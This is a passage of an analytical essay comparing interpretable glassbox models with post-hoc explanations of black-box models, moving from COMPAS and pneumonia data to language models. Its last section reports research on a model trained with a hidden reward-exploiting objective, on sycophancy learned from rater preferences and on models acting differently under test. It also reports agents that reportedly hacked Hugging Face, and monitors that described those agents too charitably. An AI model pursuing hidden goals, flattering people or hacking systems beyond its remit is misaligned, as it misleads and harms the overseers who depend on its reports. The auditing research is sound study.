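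In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), Rudin used experiences like this to argue generally against the habit of training a black-box model for a serious decision and then attaching a post-hoc explanation to it.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily trade off. The belief was common at the time, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, treats it as acknowledged that GAMs perform worse than more complex models. Rudin reprints a graph of the supposed trade-off from a funding call by DARPA, the American defence research agency, and points out that its axes have no units and that it was drawn without data. In her view, when a table's columns are meaningful and well prepared, complex and simple methods often show no significant difference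 in performance. On the grid data, methods differed by at most 1 per cent, and cleaning up the data made a larger difference.

This is a good reason to have a readable model during development. It doesn't settle which model to deploy, because a team could use a readable model to clean its data and then train a black box on the cleaned data.

Rudin's second argument is that a post-hoc explanation must misrepresent the black box in some cases. If it matched the black box completely, it would be the same as the black box, and people could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a user can't tell which those are.

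An explanation can also reproduce a model's predictions while calculating them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had a weight even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. But the scores seem to depend on COMPAS's inputs in nonlinear ways, which a linear model can't capture. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so its weight may only reflect the nonlinear effects that the linear model missed.

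The fidelity argument works best against explanations that stand in for a whole model. A narrower statement, such as "Changing asthma from no to yes lowers this patient's predicted risk by three points", can be exactly true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the model. Rudin objects that such partial explanations may contain too little information to be useful. She shows two maps of the image regions a network relied on, which look essentially the same even though one is evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky and the other is evidence that it shows a flute.

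COMPAS is also her main example of the harm secrecy does. It takes more than 130 inputs, which staff enter from a survey. If they mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of surveys will contain at least one error. Rudin compares it with a three-rule model that an algorithm found in records from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward data, the model's error rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

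The comparison reflects badly on COMPAS, but COMPAS is a weak benchmark. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that people could probably understand it if its owner published it. Stronger black boxes don't gain much accuracy on these data either. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020), which Caruana co-wrote, tested several methods on records from the same county. Boosted trees, a black-box method that adds up many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.745, against 0.743 for an EBM and 0.727 for logistic regression.

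Rudin thinks companies sell secret models because nobody would pay for a model with only three rules, and because the company faces no consequences when a typing error keeps someone in prison. She therefore proposes a legal ban on black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She concedes that too broad a ban could drive companies away from useful work.

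### Where the two differ

Caruana and Rudin both want people to start with a readable model instead of explaining an unreadable one. Caruana's main concern is misleading patterns in the data. Even with a perfect explanation and a vendor who disclosed everything, a black box would still have learned that asthma protects people from pneumonia. Rudin also writes that confounding "haunts a vast number of datasets", but much of her case would hold even if the data were clean. A defendant would still need to check the score used to decide bail, and a judge would need to know that COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is.

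They also have different models in mind. Rudin counts additive models as one interpretable form, but for tabular data she often favours sparse ones, on the grounds that people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Her group's algorithms look for the model that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where size might be the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, a rule has to cut the error by a full percentage point to earn its place. An EBM has no such penalty, and Caruana keeps every input and looks at every graph.

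The penalty puts small groups at a disadvantage. If a condition affects fewer than 1 per cent of patients, a rule about it can't reduce the error by a full point, even if it corrects every mistake the model makes on them. Chang and colleagues found something similar when they compared the ordinary EBM, which trains on each input in turn, with a sparser version that trains at each step on whichever input helps most. On the Florida records, the sparser version's prediction loss was only 0.5 per cent higher overall but 6 per cent higher for Asian defendants, though there were only 31 of them. On census data about income, its loss was 5 per cent higher overall and 19 per cent higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other".

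The sparser model also showed almost no effect of race in the Florida data, where the ordinary EBM showed a clear one. Someone checking the sparser model for bias would have been reassured, although race may still have affected its predictions through other inputs correlated with it.

I think this counts heavily against sparsity for the expert review that Caruana wants. But some of Rudin's readers have to use the model on the spot. A judge in a courtroom can work through three rules and notice that somebody has entered the wrong age, which is hardly possible with dozens of graphs.

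### Distillation as an audit

Caruana has used distillation, a method that Rudin's fidelity argument seems to rule out. It involves training one model to imitate another's predictions. In the 2018 paper *Distill-and-Compare*, he, Sarah Tan and two colleagues trained GAMs to imitate the scores of black boxes, including COMPAS. They trained a second GAM on people's actual outcomes and treated differences between the two sets of curves as clues to what was peculiar about the black box.

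Rudin's objection applies here because the imitator is a separate model. It may give weight to race where the original gives none, as ProPublica's model may have done. The imitator also can't represent a pattern that depends on three inputs at once.

In the method's defense, an audit needs less than an explanation does. An auditor who sees a suspicious curve can test the black box by changing that input, if its owner allows queries, so a false lead wastes only some time. If the owner won't reveal the formula, there may be no better place to start. Rudin makes a similar concession when she discusses a neural network for X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of machine rather than the illness. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed the problem.

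Distillation is much better at finding flaws in a black box than at ruling them out, since the curves of the GAM trained to imitate it may look harmless only because the GAM missed the pattern. If a GAM imitates the black box almost perfectly, a hospital might as well use the GAM.

### Why a simple model might do as well

Rudin grew frustrated that people wouldn't accept the evidence that simple models perform well, so she set out to prove that such models should perform well. She starts from the Rashomon set, the set of different models that fit a data set about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named it after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In the interview with Scallan, Rudin compares the set to a sea. The larger the sea of good models, the better the chance that one of them is simple, fair, or has some other property people want.

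Noise in the outcomes increases the number of models that are about equally accurate. Suppose a complex model could classify 95 per cent of patients correctly and a simple one 90 per cent if outcomes followed strictly from the inputs. Now suppose chance reverses the outcome for 30 per cent of patients. The complex model will then be right for about 68 per cent of patients and the simple one for 66 per cent, so the gap shrinks from five points to two. The complex model is also more likely to learn some of the noise because it is more flexible, and this may eliminate the rest of its lead.

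Rudin formalized this with Lesia Semenova and others. They use the Rashomon ratio, the fraction of models in a given class that belong to the Rashomon set. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* gives conditions under which a large ratio makes a simpler model likely to perform about as well. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds a reason to expect large ratios. When data are noisy, analysts who test on held-out cases find that complicated models do badly, so they move to simpler classes, where the ratio is larger. These results don't guarantee a good simple model for any particular dataset, and they give little reason to expect one where the inputs precisely determine the outcomes.

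Large Rashomon sets also make it risky to draw conclusions from a single model. Chang and colleagues trained several kinds of GAM on the Florida records. Two had nearly the same accuracy, but one showed no effect of race and the other showed a strong effect. On intensive-care data, the EBM's risk curve for blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those round numbers. A GAM built from smooth curves missed the dips. But when the researchers generated artificial outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, the EBM still produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175.

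So a pattern that looks like the effect of treatment may partly come from the algorithm. Rudin suggests checking across the Rashomon set to see which inputs matter in every good model. Caruana's reviewers could apply this idea by trusting a strange curve more if it appears in several kinds of GAM.

### How far behind are EBMs?

Chang and colleagues compared EBMs with other models on ten data sets. An EBM without pair terms had an average AUC of 0.866, the same as boosted trees and higher than random forests (0.855) and logistic regression (0.853). The EBM fell behind most clearly on one set of intensive-care records, where it scored 0.834 and a random forest scored 0.860. The study included no neural networks, and its boosted trees were limited to three levels of splits.

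*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) was a harder test, comparing 16 kinds of model on 51 tables picked by hand from 1,053. It rates models on the Elo scale from chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. A random forest with default settings scores 1,000. With tuning and several versions combined, the EBM scored 1,292 and the best model, a neural network, scored 1,569. Given that difference, the network should beat the EBM on about 83 per cent of tables.

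Elo counts wins and ignores their size. A lead of 0.001 AUC is worth as much as a lead of 0.1, so the individual tables are more informative. These are AUCs for the tuned and combined EBM and for the best other single model:

| What the model predicts | EBM | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower in financial trouble | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Credit-card default | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Diabetes | 0.840 | 0.844 |
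| Diabetic patient's return to hospital | 0.665 | 0.672 |
| Company bankruptcy | 0.964 | 0.981 |
| Defects in software | 0.736 | 0.776 |
| Driver's use of a coupon | 0.807 | 0.852 |

The first four rows involve the kind of decision Caruana and Rudin write about, and on these the EBM trails by less than 0.01. It does much worse on some physical measurements. Its typical error was 45 per cent larger than the best model's on a table of protein properties and 80 per cent larger on one of aircraft wing noise. Rudin's account of noise in data fits this pattern fairly well, although it doesn't obviously explain the result for the coupon data, which records human choices.

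The EBM did badly on one medical table, which was used to predict the level of risk in pregnancy. Its log loss, an error measure that penalizes confident mistakes heavily, was 0.557, compared with 0.405 for the best model. A method that only looks up the most similar past cases also beat the EBM here, at 0.490, although it came last overall. The table may contain near-copies of the same records, which would give that method an advantage. If it doesn't, a hospital should take the EBM's loss of accuracy seriously.

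The best of the newer competitors are pretrained tabular models. Each is a large neural network trained in advance on many other tables. To make a prediction, it takes in the rows of a new table together with the new case, and needs no further training. These models are black boxes, and they have improved quickly. *TabTune* (2025) reports that they are typically two to four percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. In September 2026, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported an Elo of 1,866 on TabArena for one of them, and a higher rating for a slower version of the same model. *TabAbax* (2026) lists the EBM with default settings at 1,191.5. Tuning and combining added 90 points to the EBM's rating in 2025, which would close only a small part of the gap of more than 600 points.

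Caruana had reasonable support when he declared in 2022 that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability was over. His claim is no longer true of tabular data in general, but judging by the published accuracy margins, it is still nearly true for many datasets about people's health and finances.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models at identifying people who had had a heart attack, using answers from 442,067 Americans. The EBM scored 0.8430, and the best model, the pretrained TabICL, scored 0.8440. The choice of inputs mattered far more. Two of them, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, were largely consequences of having a bad heart, and removing them lowered every model's score by about 0.05. But plain logistic regression scored 0.8405,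 so almost any sensible method would have been adequate for this task, and the two pretrained models tested were older ones.

The study also shows how much Rudin's proposed ban would depend on what "equally well" means. The researchers had decided beforehand to ignore differences below 0.005 AUC. By that standard, the EBM performs as well as all nine other models, and the law would bar the black boxes. If the law required a strict tie, TabICL would be exempt because its AUC is 0.001 higher than the EBM's.

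### Do such gaps matter for a decision?

On the hospital readmission data, the best model correctly ranks seven more pairs of patients per thousand than the EBM does. That could matter in a system that handles millions of people. But AUC averages over every possible cut-off, while a hospital acts on only one. A small difference in AUC may change few or many decisions at that cut-off, so the hospital would have to count them.

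The source of the extra accuracy also matters. If Caruana is right about what raises test scores, some of a black box's lead may come from learning harmful patterns more thoroughly. TabArena can't show whether this happens, because it uses tables suited to a random split into training and test rows, and Erickson and colleagues left out data that change over time or between groups. A lead on the benchmark therefore shows higher accuracy only on new cases of the same kind, treated in the same way.

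However, a readable model's advantages can be smaller than they look. In the heart study, a single cut-off caught 89 per cent of men's past heart attacks but only 75 per cent of women's. The researchers shrank the gap to about one percentage point by editing the EBM's curves and baseline. They got practically the same result from boosted trees by giving men and women different cut-offs, without inspecting or editing the model. That worked because they already knew which groups to compare.

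### The case for validation over understanding

Some writers on medical ethics and medical AI think it is a mistake to prefer readable models at all. The philosopher Alex John London drew the same comparison with drugs as LeCun in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019, citing lithium, which doctors have long prescribed without fully knowing why it works. London argued that if careful tests show a model is more accurate for a particular use, insisting on a less accurate one that doctors can follow will harm patients.

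London's argument is strongest when the accuracy gap is large. When an EBM is within 0.005 of the best black box, patients lose little or nothing if the EBM is used, so the argument gives no reason to prefer the black box.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current post-hoc explanations can't tell a doctor whether to trust a particular prediction, partly because a map of the important regions in a scan doesn't show how the model used them. People often cite the paper against interpretability in general, but it is mainly about post-hoc explanations. Rudin makes the same point with her husky and flute example. She concludes that people should build models that need no such explanation, while Ghassemi and her colleagues conclude that hospitals should rely on thorough validation, including tests on patients from other institutions.

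Testing a model at a second hospital catches some errors that matter to Caruana. For example, a network that relies on the word "portable" may fail at a hospital with different equipment. But such testing would probably not have caught the asthma error, because doctors at the second hospital would also have rushed their asthmatics into care.

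## Does the argument reach deep networks, large language models and alignment?

Caruana's claim that models no longer have to trade accuracy for readability applies only to tabular data, which every accuracy comparison so far has used. It does not cover the X-rays, scans and doctors' notes that hospitals also hold.

### Why the remedy stops at tables

A doctor can read an EBM because its curves show how risk changes with things the doctor understands, such as age. An EBM trained on chest X-rays would have one curve per pixel. The curve for row 40, column 60 would show how risk changes with the brightness of that pixel, but the pixel would show a different part of the lung if the patient stood an inch further left. Adding terms for pairs of pixels would hardly help, because a tumour is a pattern across thousands of pixels and a 200 by 200 image already has nearly 800 million pairs.

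Text has the same problem. *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022), which Caruana co-wrote, starts from additive models with one term per word. Such a model gives "good" the same score in "not good" as anywhere else. Adding terms for phrases fixes that example, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases. In one collection of financial news, 91 per cent of the three-word phrases in the training data appeared only once, too rarely for a model to learn from them.

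Post-hoc methods that score each word separately have a similar problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives a fact-checking example in which the same name appears in the claim and the evidence. The match supports the claim, but a score for either word alone can't show that.

Caruana also helped to develop neural additive models, which give each input its own small neural network and add up the outputs. The networks replace the small trees of an EBM, but the model is still a sum of one curve per input, so the curve for a single pixel is no more meaningful than it is in an EBM.

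Rudin has gone further with images. In HealthExec's *Prominent tech scholar*, she said her group's interpretable networks for mammograms were as accurate as black-box ones and could replace them wherever medicine uses images. Her paper against explaining black boxes describes one such design, which compares patches of a new image with patches from training images and adds up the similarity scores, so a radiologist can see which earlier cases drove the result. An ordinary deep network still computes the similarity, so the radiologist can't always tell why two patches were scored as alike.

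### Language models as readers of glassbox models

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are far harder to interpret than a pneumonia model. Caruana and his colleagues have used them to help check glassbox models. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 look for suspicious patterns in an EBM trained on the old pneumonia data. The whole model was too long for GPT-4 to process at once, so they converted each graph into a list of intervals and scores and supplied the graphs one at a time. GPT-4 summarised each graph, then ranked the surprises across all of them.

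It flagged impossible albumin readings below zero, and falls in risk at heart rates above 170 and at very high levels of creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys. For creatinine, it suggested that the sickest patients might have received more aggressive care, the same explanation the doctors had given for asthma.

Lengerich and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they had no list of known faults to check GPT-4 against. They also found that GPT-3.5 would invent surprising findings about pneumonia patients without having seen any model. GPT-4 made a subtler mistake. Asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old, it converted the age score of 0.29 to a probability and answered 57.2 per cent. That score covers only the effect of age. Adding the baseline of −2.197 from the asthma example above gives a risk of about 13 per cent. Lengerich, Caruana and their co-authors accepted GPT-4's answer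 as correct, even though they know these graphs well.

Liu and Yang (2026) ran this missing kind of test in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They trained four kinds of model on data from a stroke trial with 19,435 patients: logistic regression, EBMs, boosted trees and neural networks. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies and mixed these with eight clean models. Some flaws made the model underestimate risk in a group defined by two or three conditions. Others reversed the effect of an established risk factor, much as the pneumonia records had made asthma look protective, or added an implausible jump in predicted risk. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It had access to the models' predictions but not their weights, and its instructions did not mention planted flaws.

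GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. A script by Liu and Yang found all 24, but they wrote it knowing what kinds of flaw to look for. The language model also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of its 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 per cent failed. Most of these described something real but very small, and 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something that was not in the audited model.

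This is the best evidence so far against Caruana's premise that people can't find harmful patterns in a black box. It comes from models with 25 meaningful inputs and fairly large flaws. The group flaw, for example, cut the predicted odds of a bad outcome by nearly two-thirds. Within those limits, an auditor with enough patience and medical knowledge did not need a readable model. But the four kinds of model had almost identical AUCs, between 0.789 and 0.794, so a hospital with these data would gain nothing by using a black box that it then had to audit.

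A glassbox model is still easier to repair. A hospital could patch a black box from outside by adding a fixed amount to every asthmatic's log-odds. But if asthma shifts the black box's prediction by different amounts in different patients, the fixed amount will be too much for some and too little for others.

### Language models as builders

A language model can also help to train a readable model and then drop out. Singh, Askari and colleagues pass each word or short phrase separately through BERT, an early language model, which turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Phrases with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. The predictor is:

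log(p / (1 − p)) = β + w · Σ φ(phraseᵢ)

Here φ is the embedding and w is a single list of weights. Training learns only w, whose length stays the same however many phrases there are, so similar phrases can inform the score of a phrase that appeared only once. Afterwards, the researchers multiply each embedding by w to get one fixed score per phrase. Prediction then needs only a table of phrases and scores.

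The resulting model, Aug-GAM, was more accurate than older readable methods on four sets of short texts. BERT itself did better still after further training on each task:

| Accuracy (%) | Best older readable method | Aug-GAM | BERT, trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 86.4 | 92.8 | 98.0 |
| Film reviews, first set | 78.7 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| Film reviews, second set | 83.4 | 86.9 | 92.4 |
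| Emotion in tweets | 89.2 | 89.5 | 93.6 |

The gap of four to six points is much larger than the typical gap on medical data in tables, and BERT is tiny by today's standards. Anyone can look up a phrase in the table of scores, but the table is too long to read in full, because the first set of film reviews alone contains nearly 150,000 different three-word phrases.

More recent language models can write the readable model. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, give a language model up to 100 training cases and ask for one rule, written as a short program. Their software scores the rule on all the training data, gives more weight to cases that the existing rules get wrong, and requests another rule. The final model typically has between about 5 and 14 rules and makes predictions without a language model. With 1,200 training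 rows, the method's average error on seven tabular datasets was 22.5 per cent, against 23.4 per cent for a conventional rule search given samples of the same size.

The advantage seems to come from background knowledge, since errors rose when the researchers replaced the names of columns and values with meaningless labels. That knowledge might not have corrected the pneumonia model. A language model might well propose that asthma raises the risk of death, but the software would score that rule against records in which asthmatics mostly survived, and would probably reject it.

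In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) sought models that language models, instead of people, could interpret. They had AI coding agents repeatedly redesign models for tabular data, aiming for accurate predictions and a printed description from which another language model could work out those predictions. One design, a relative of the EBM, ranked almost as high for accuracy as TabPFN, a pretrained black box. The language model correctly answered 71 per cent of the test questions about this design, against 17 per cent for TabPFN. Data-analysis agents equipped with the new models scored 8 to 73 per cent higher on a benchmark of complete analyses.

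These tests measure whether the reader can calculate a prediction, but Caruana also wants the reader to notice when the prediction is wrong and object to it. A language model could calculate exactly how much asthma lowers the predicted risk without flagging it as a mistake.

### Can a language model be readable itself?

Rudin's advice to build a readable model assumes that one can be built. Leonelli (2026) writes in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Some researchers have tried to make the language model itself more readable.

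The clearest attempt comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network in today's language models, on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

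One task was to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The circuit for this has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later component copies the type to the end of the text. Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. After studying this circuit, the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model fail. The model did fail, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Reading the circuit had exposed a fault that people could then confirm, much as a strange curve does in an EBM.

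Gao, Rajaram and colleagues describe weight-sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while large language models have many billions. They examined three circuits by hand, and each took a researcher about a day. They have also begun training sparse models to mirror ordinary ones, so that people could read the sparse copy, but those results are preliminary. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be understood individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

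Other designs make different tradeoffs. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) survey five families of them in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. Concept bottleneck models first score a list of human-named concepts, then predict from those scores alone, so they lose any useful information the list leaves out. Some versions recover accuracy by adding a second channel that isn't tied to named concepts, but a harmful pattern could also pass through it. Backpack models are still partly additive. Each word has several fixed vectors, roughly one per meaning, and the network adds them up with weights that depend on the context. People can inspect and edit the vectors, but the sum may not capture meanings that interact. Researchers have tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale.

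Leonelli proposes leaving the language model unchanged but not letting it make the decision. The language model would extract facts from a document, such as an applicant's income and residency. A Bayesian network, a readable diagram of probabilities that experts have drawn up beforehand, would make the decision, and a language model would put the result into words. This is close in spirit to Caruana's approach, and it would let an applicant dispute a particular step. It remains a proposal, and Leonelli regards the translation from text into the network's variables as unsolved. Any bias in that translation would enter the network looking like an ordinary fact.

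### The hardest case for Caruana

Microsoft, where Caruana has spent much of his career, announced a study of MAI-DxO in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026). MAI-DxO is an AI system that works through simulated medical cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials.

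No glassbox model competes at this task. An EBM needs the same input variables for every patient, whereas a diagnostician has to decide which question to ask next and interpret any answer. London's argument for validation over understanding is strong here, though it was weak when the performance gap was 0.005 AUC.

Part of Caruana's argument still applies. A system that learned from medical writing may have absorbed patterns that were harmless in their original setting, and a good score on similar cases wouldn't reveal them. But his best example, asthma, fits diagnosis less well than predicting death. Asthma looked safe because patients who had it got prompt care and died less often, but prompt care seldom changes which disease a patient had. The argument would apply more directly if a hospital used such a system to decide who could go home.

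Caruana's argument includes no substitute for the black box in diagnosis itself. Refusing the black box means relying on physicians, who were wrong more often on these cases. Hospitals that use the black box could still keep a physician in charge, run trials, and use a glassbox model for later decisions that depend on a fixed set of measurements.

Rudin was blunter about chatbots in her HealthExec interview. She said ChatGPT gives wrong answers with confidence, so she didn't know why anyone would trust it with high-stakes decisions: "Just because it's amazingly cool does not make it trustworthy." The interview is undated but appears to come from ChatGPT's early days, and a complaint about wrong answers weakens as the answers improve. Her other complaint, that nobody really knew why approved black-box models failed in hospitals, has held up better.

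Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a trained network, might eventually answer that complaint. In the 2025 talk *What (if anything) can interpretability do for healthcare?*, Wallace judged it unclear how much useful guidance these methods can give on realistic medical tasks.

### From the asthma rule to alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) opens its chapter on transparency with Caruana and the pneumonia project, and has probably done more than anything else to connect his work with alignment. Caruana's 2022 slides cover only data and prediction, but he later co-wrote *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) with Chandan Singh and others. *Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, an anonymous draft that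 appears to be a version of that paper, lists safety and alignment among the issues raised by unreadable language models and suggests using explanations to audit the models.

The first two premises of Caruana's argument also apply well to large language models. Developers often train a chatbot partly on people's ratings of its answers. They train a second network, the reward model, to predict the ratings, and train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to prefer flattery, the chatbot becomes more flattering. A test that uses the same raters or the same reward model will then show an improvement, just as the pneumonia model scored better on its test set because it had learned the asthma pattern.

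The comparison fails in one important respect, because a language model's behaviour depends on all the text it receives, which can include signs that someone is testing it. The asthma term is a fixed number, the same whether a doctor is inspecting the model or using it. A language model's good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested how well auditors could uncover a language model's hidden objective in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, using documents that described invented flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model also came to exploit flaws that the documents described but its later training never rewarded. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective.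 The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

For Liu and Yang's stroke models, by contrast, queries alone were nearly always enough, and access to the weights of two neural networks barely improved GPT-6 Astra's description of them. But an auditor limited to queries has far more to test in a chatbot, which accepts any text, than in a stroke model, which has 25 inputs.

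The three teams' success is encouraging for mechanistic interpretability, but only some of their evidence came from tools that break a network's internal activity into recognisable concepts, and some came from searching the training data. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas Caruana worried in the 1990s about patterns that nobody had any reason to suspect.

Their task was also only to find the objective, which is easier than repairing the model. Deleting an EBM's asthma term leaves every other term unchanged. In an ordinary neural network, one neuron usually takes part in many unrelated computations, so changing it to fix one can affect others. Even in OpenAI's sparse models, only some of the neurons and channels that the researchers checked kept a single meaning across ordinary code.

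Readable models may be more useful for watching AI systems than for replacing them. Kumar and colleagues point to an investigation by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators had to sort a large number of the agents' messages. METR had found that language models tended to give "an overly charitable picture" of the agents' reasoning, so for some of the sorting the investigators worked with AI agents to write simple text-search patterns instead of asking language models to classify the messages. A person can read such a pattern and check the messages it picks out, but it will miss any kind of message that nobody thought to search for.
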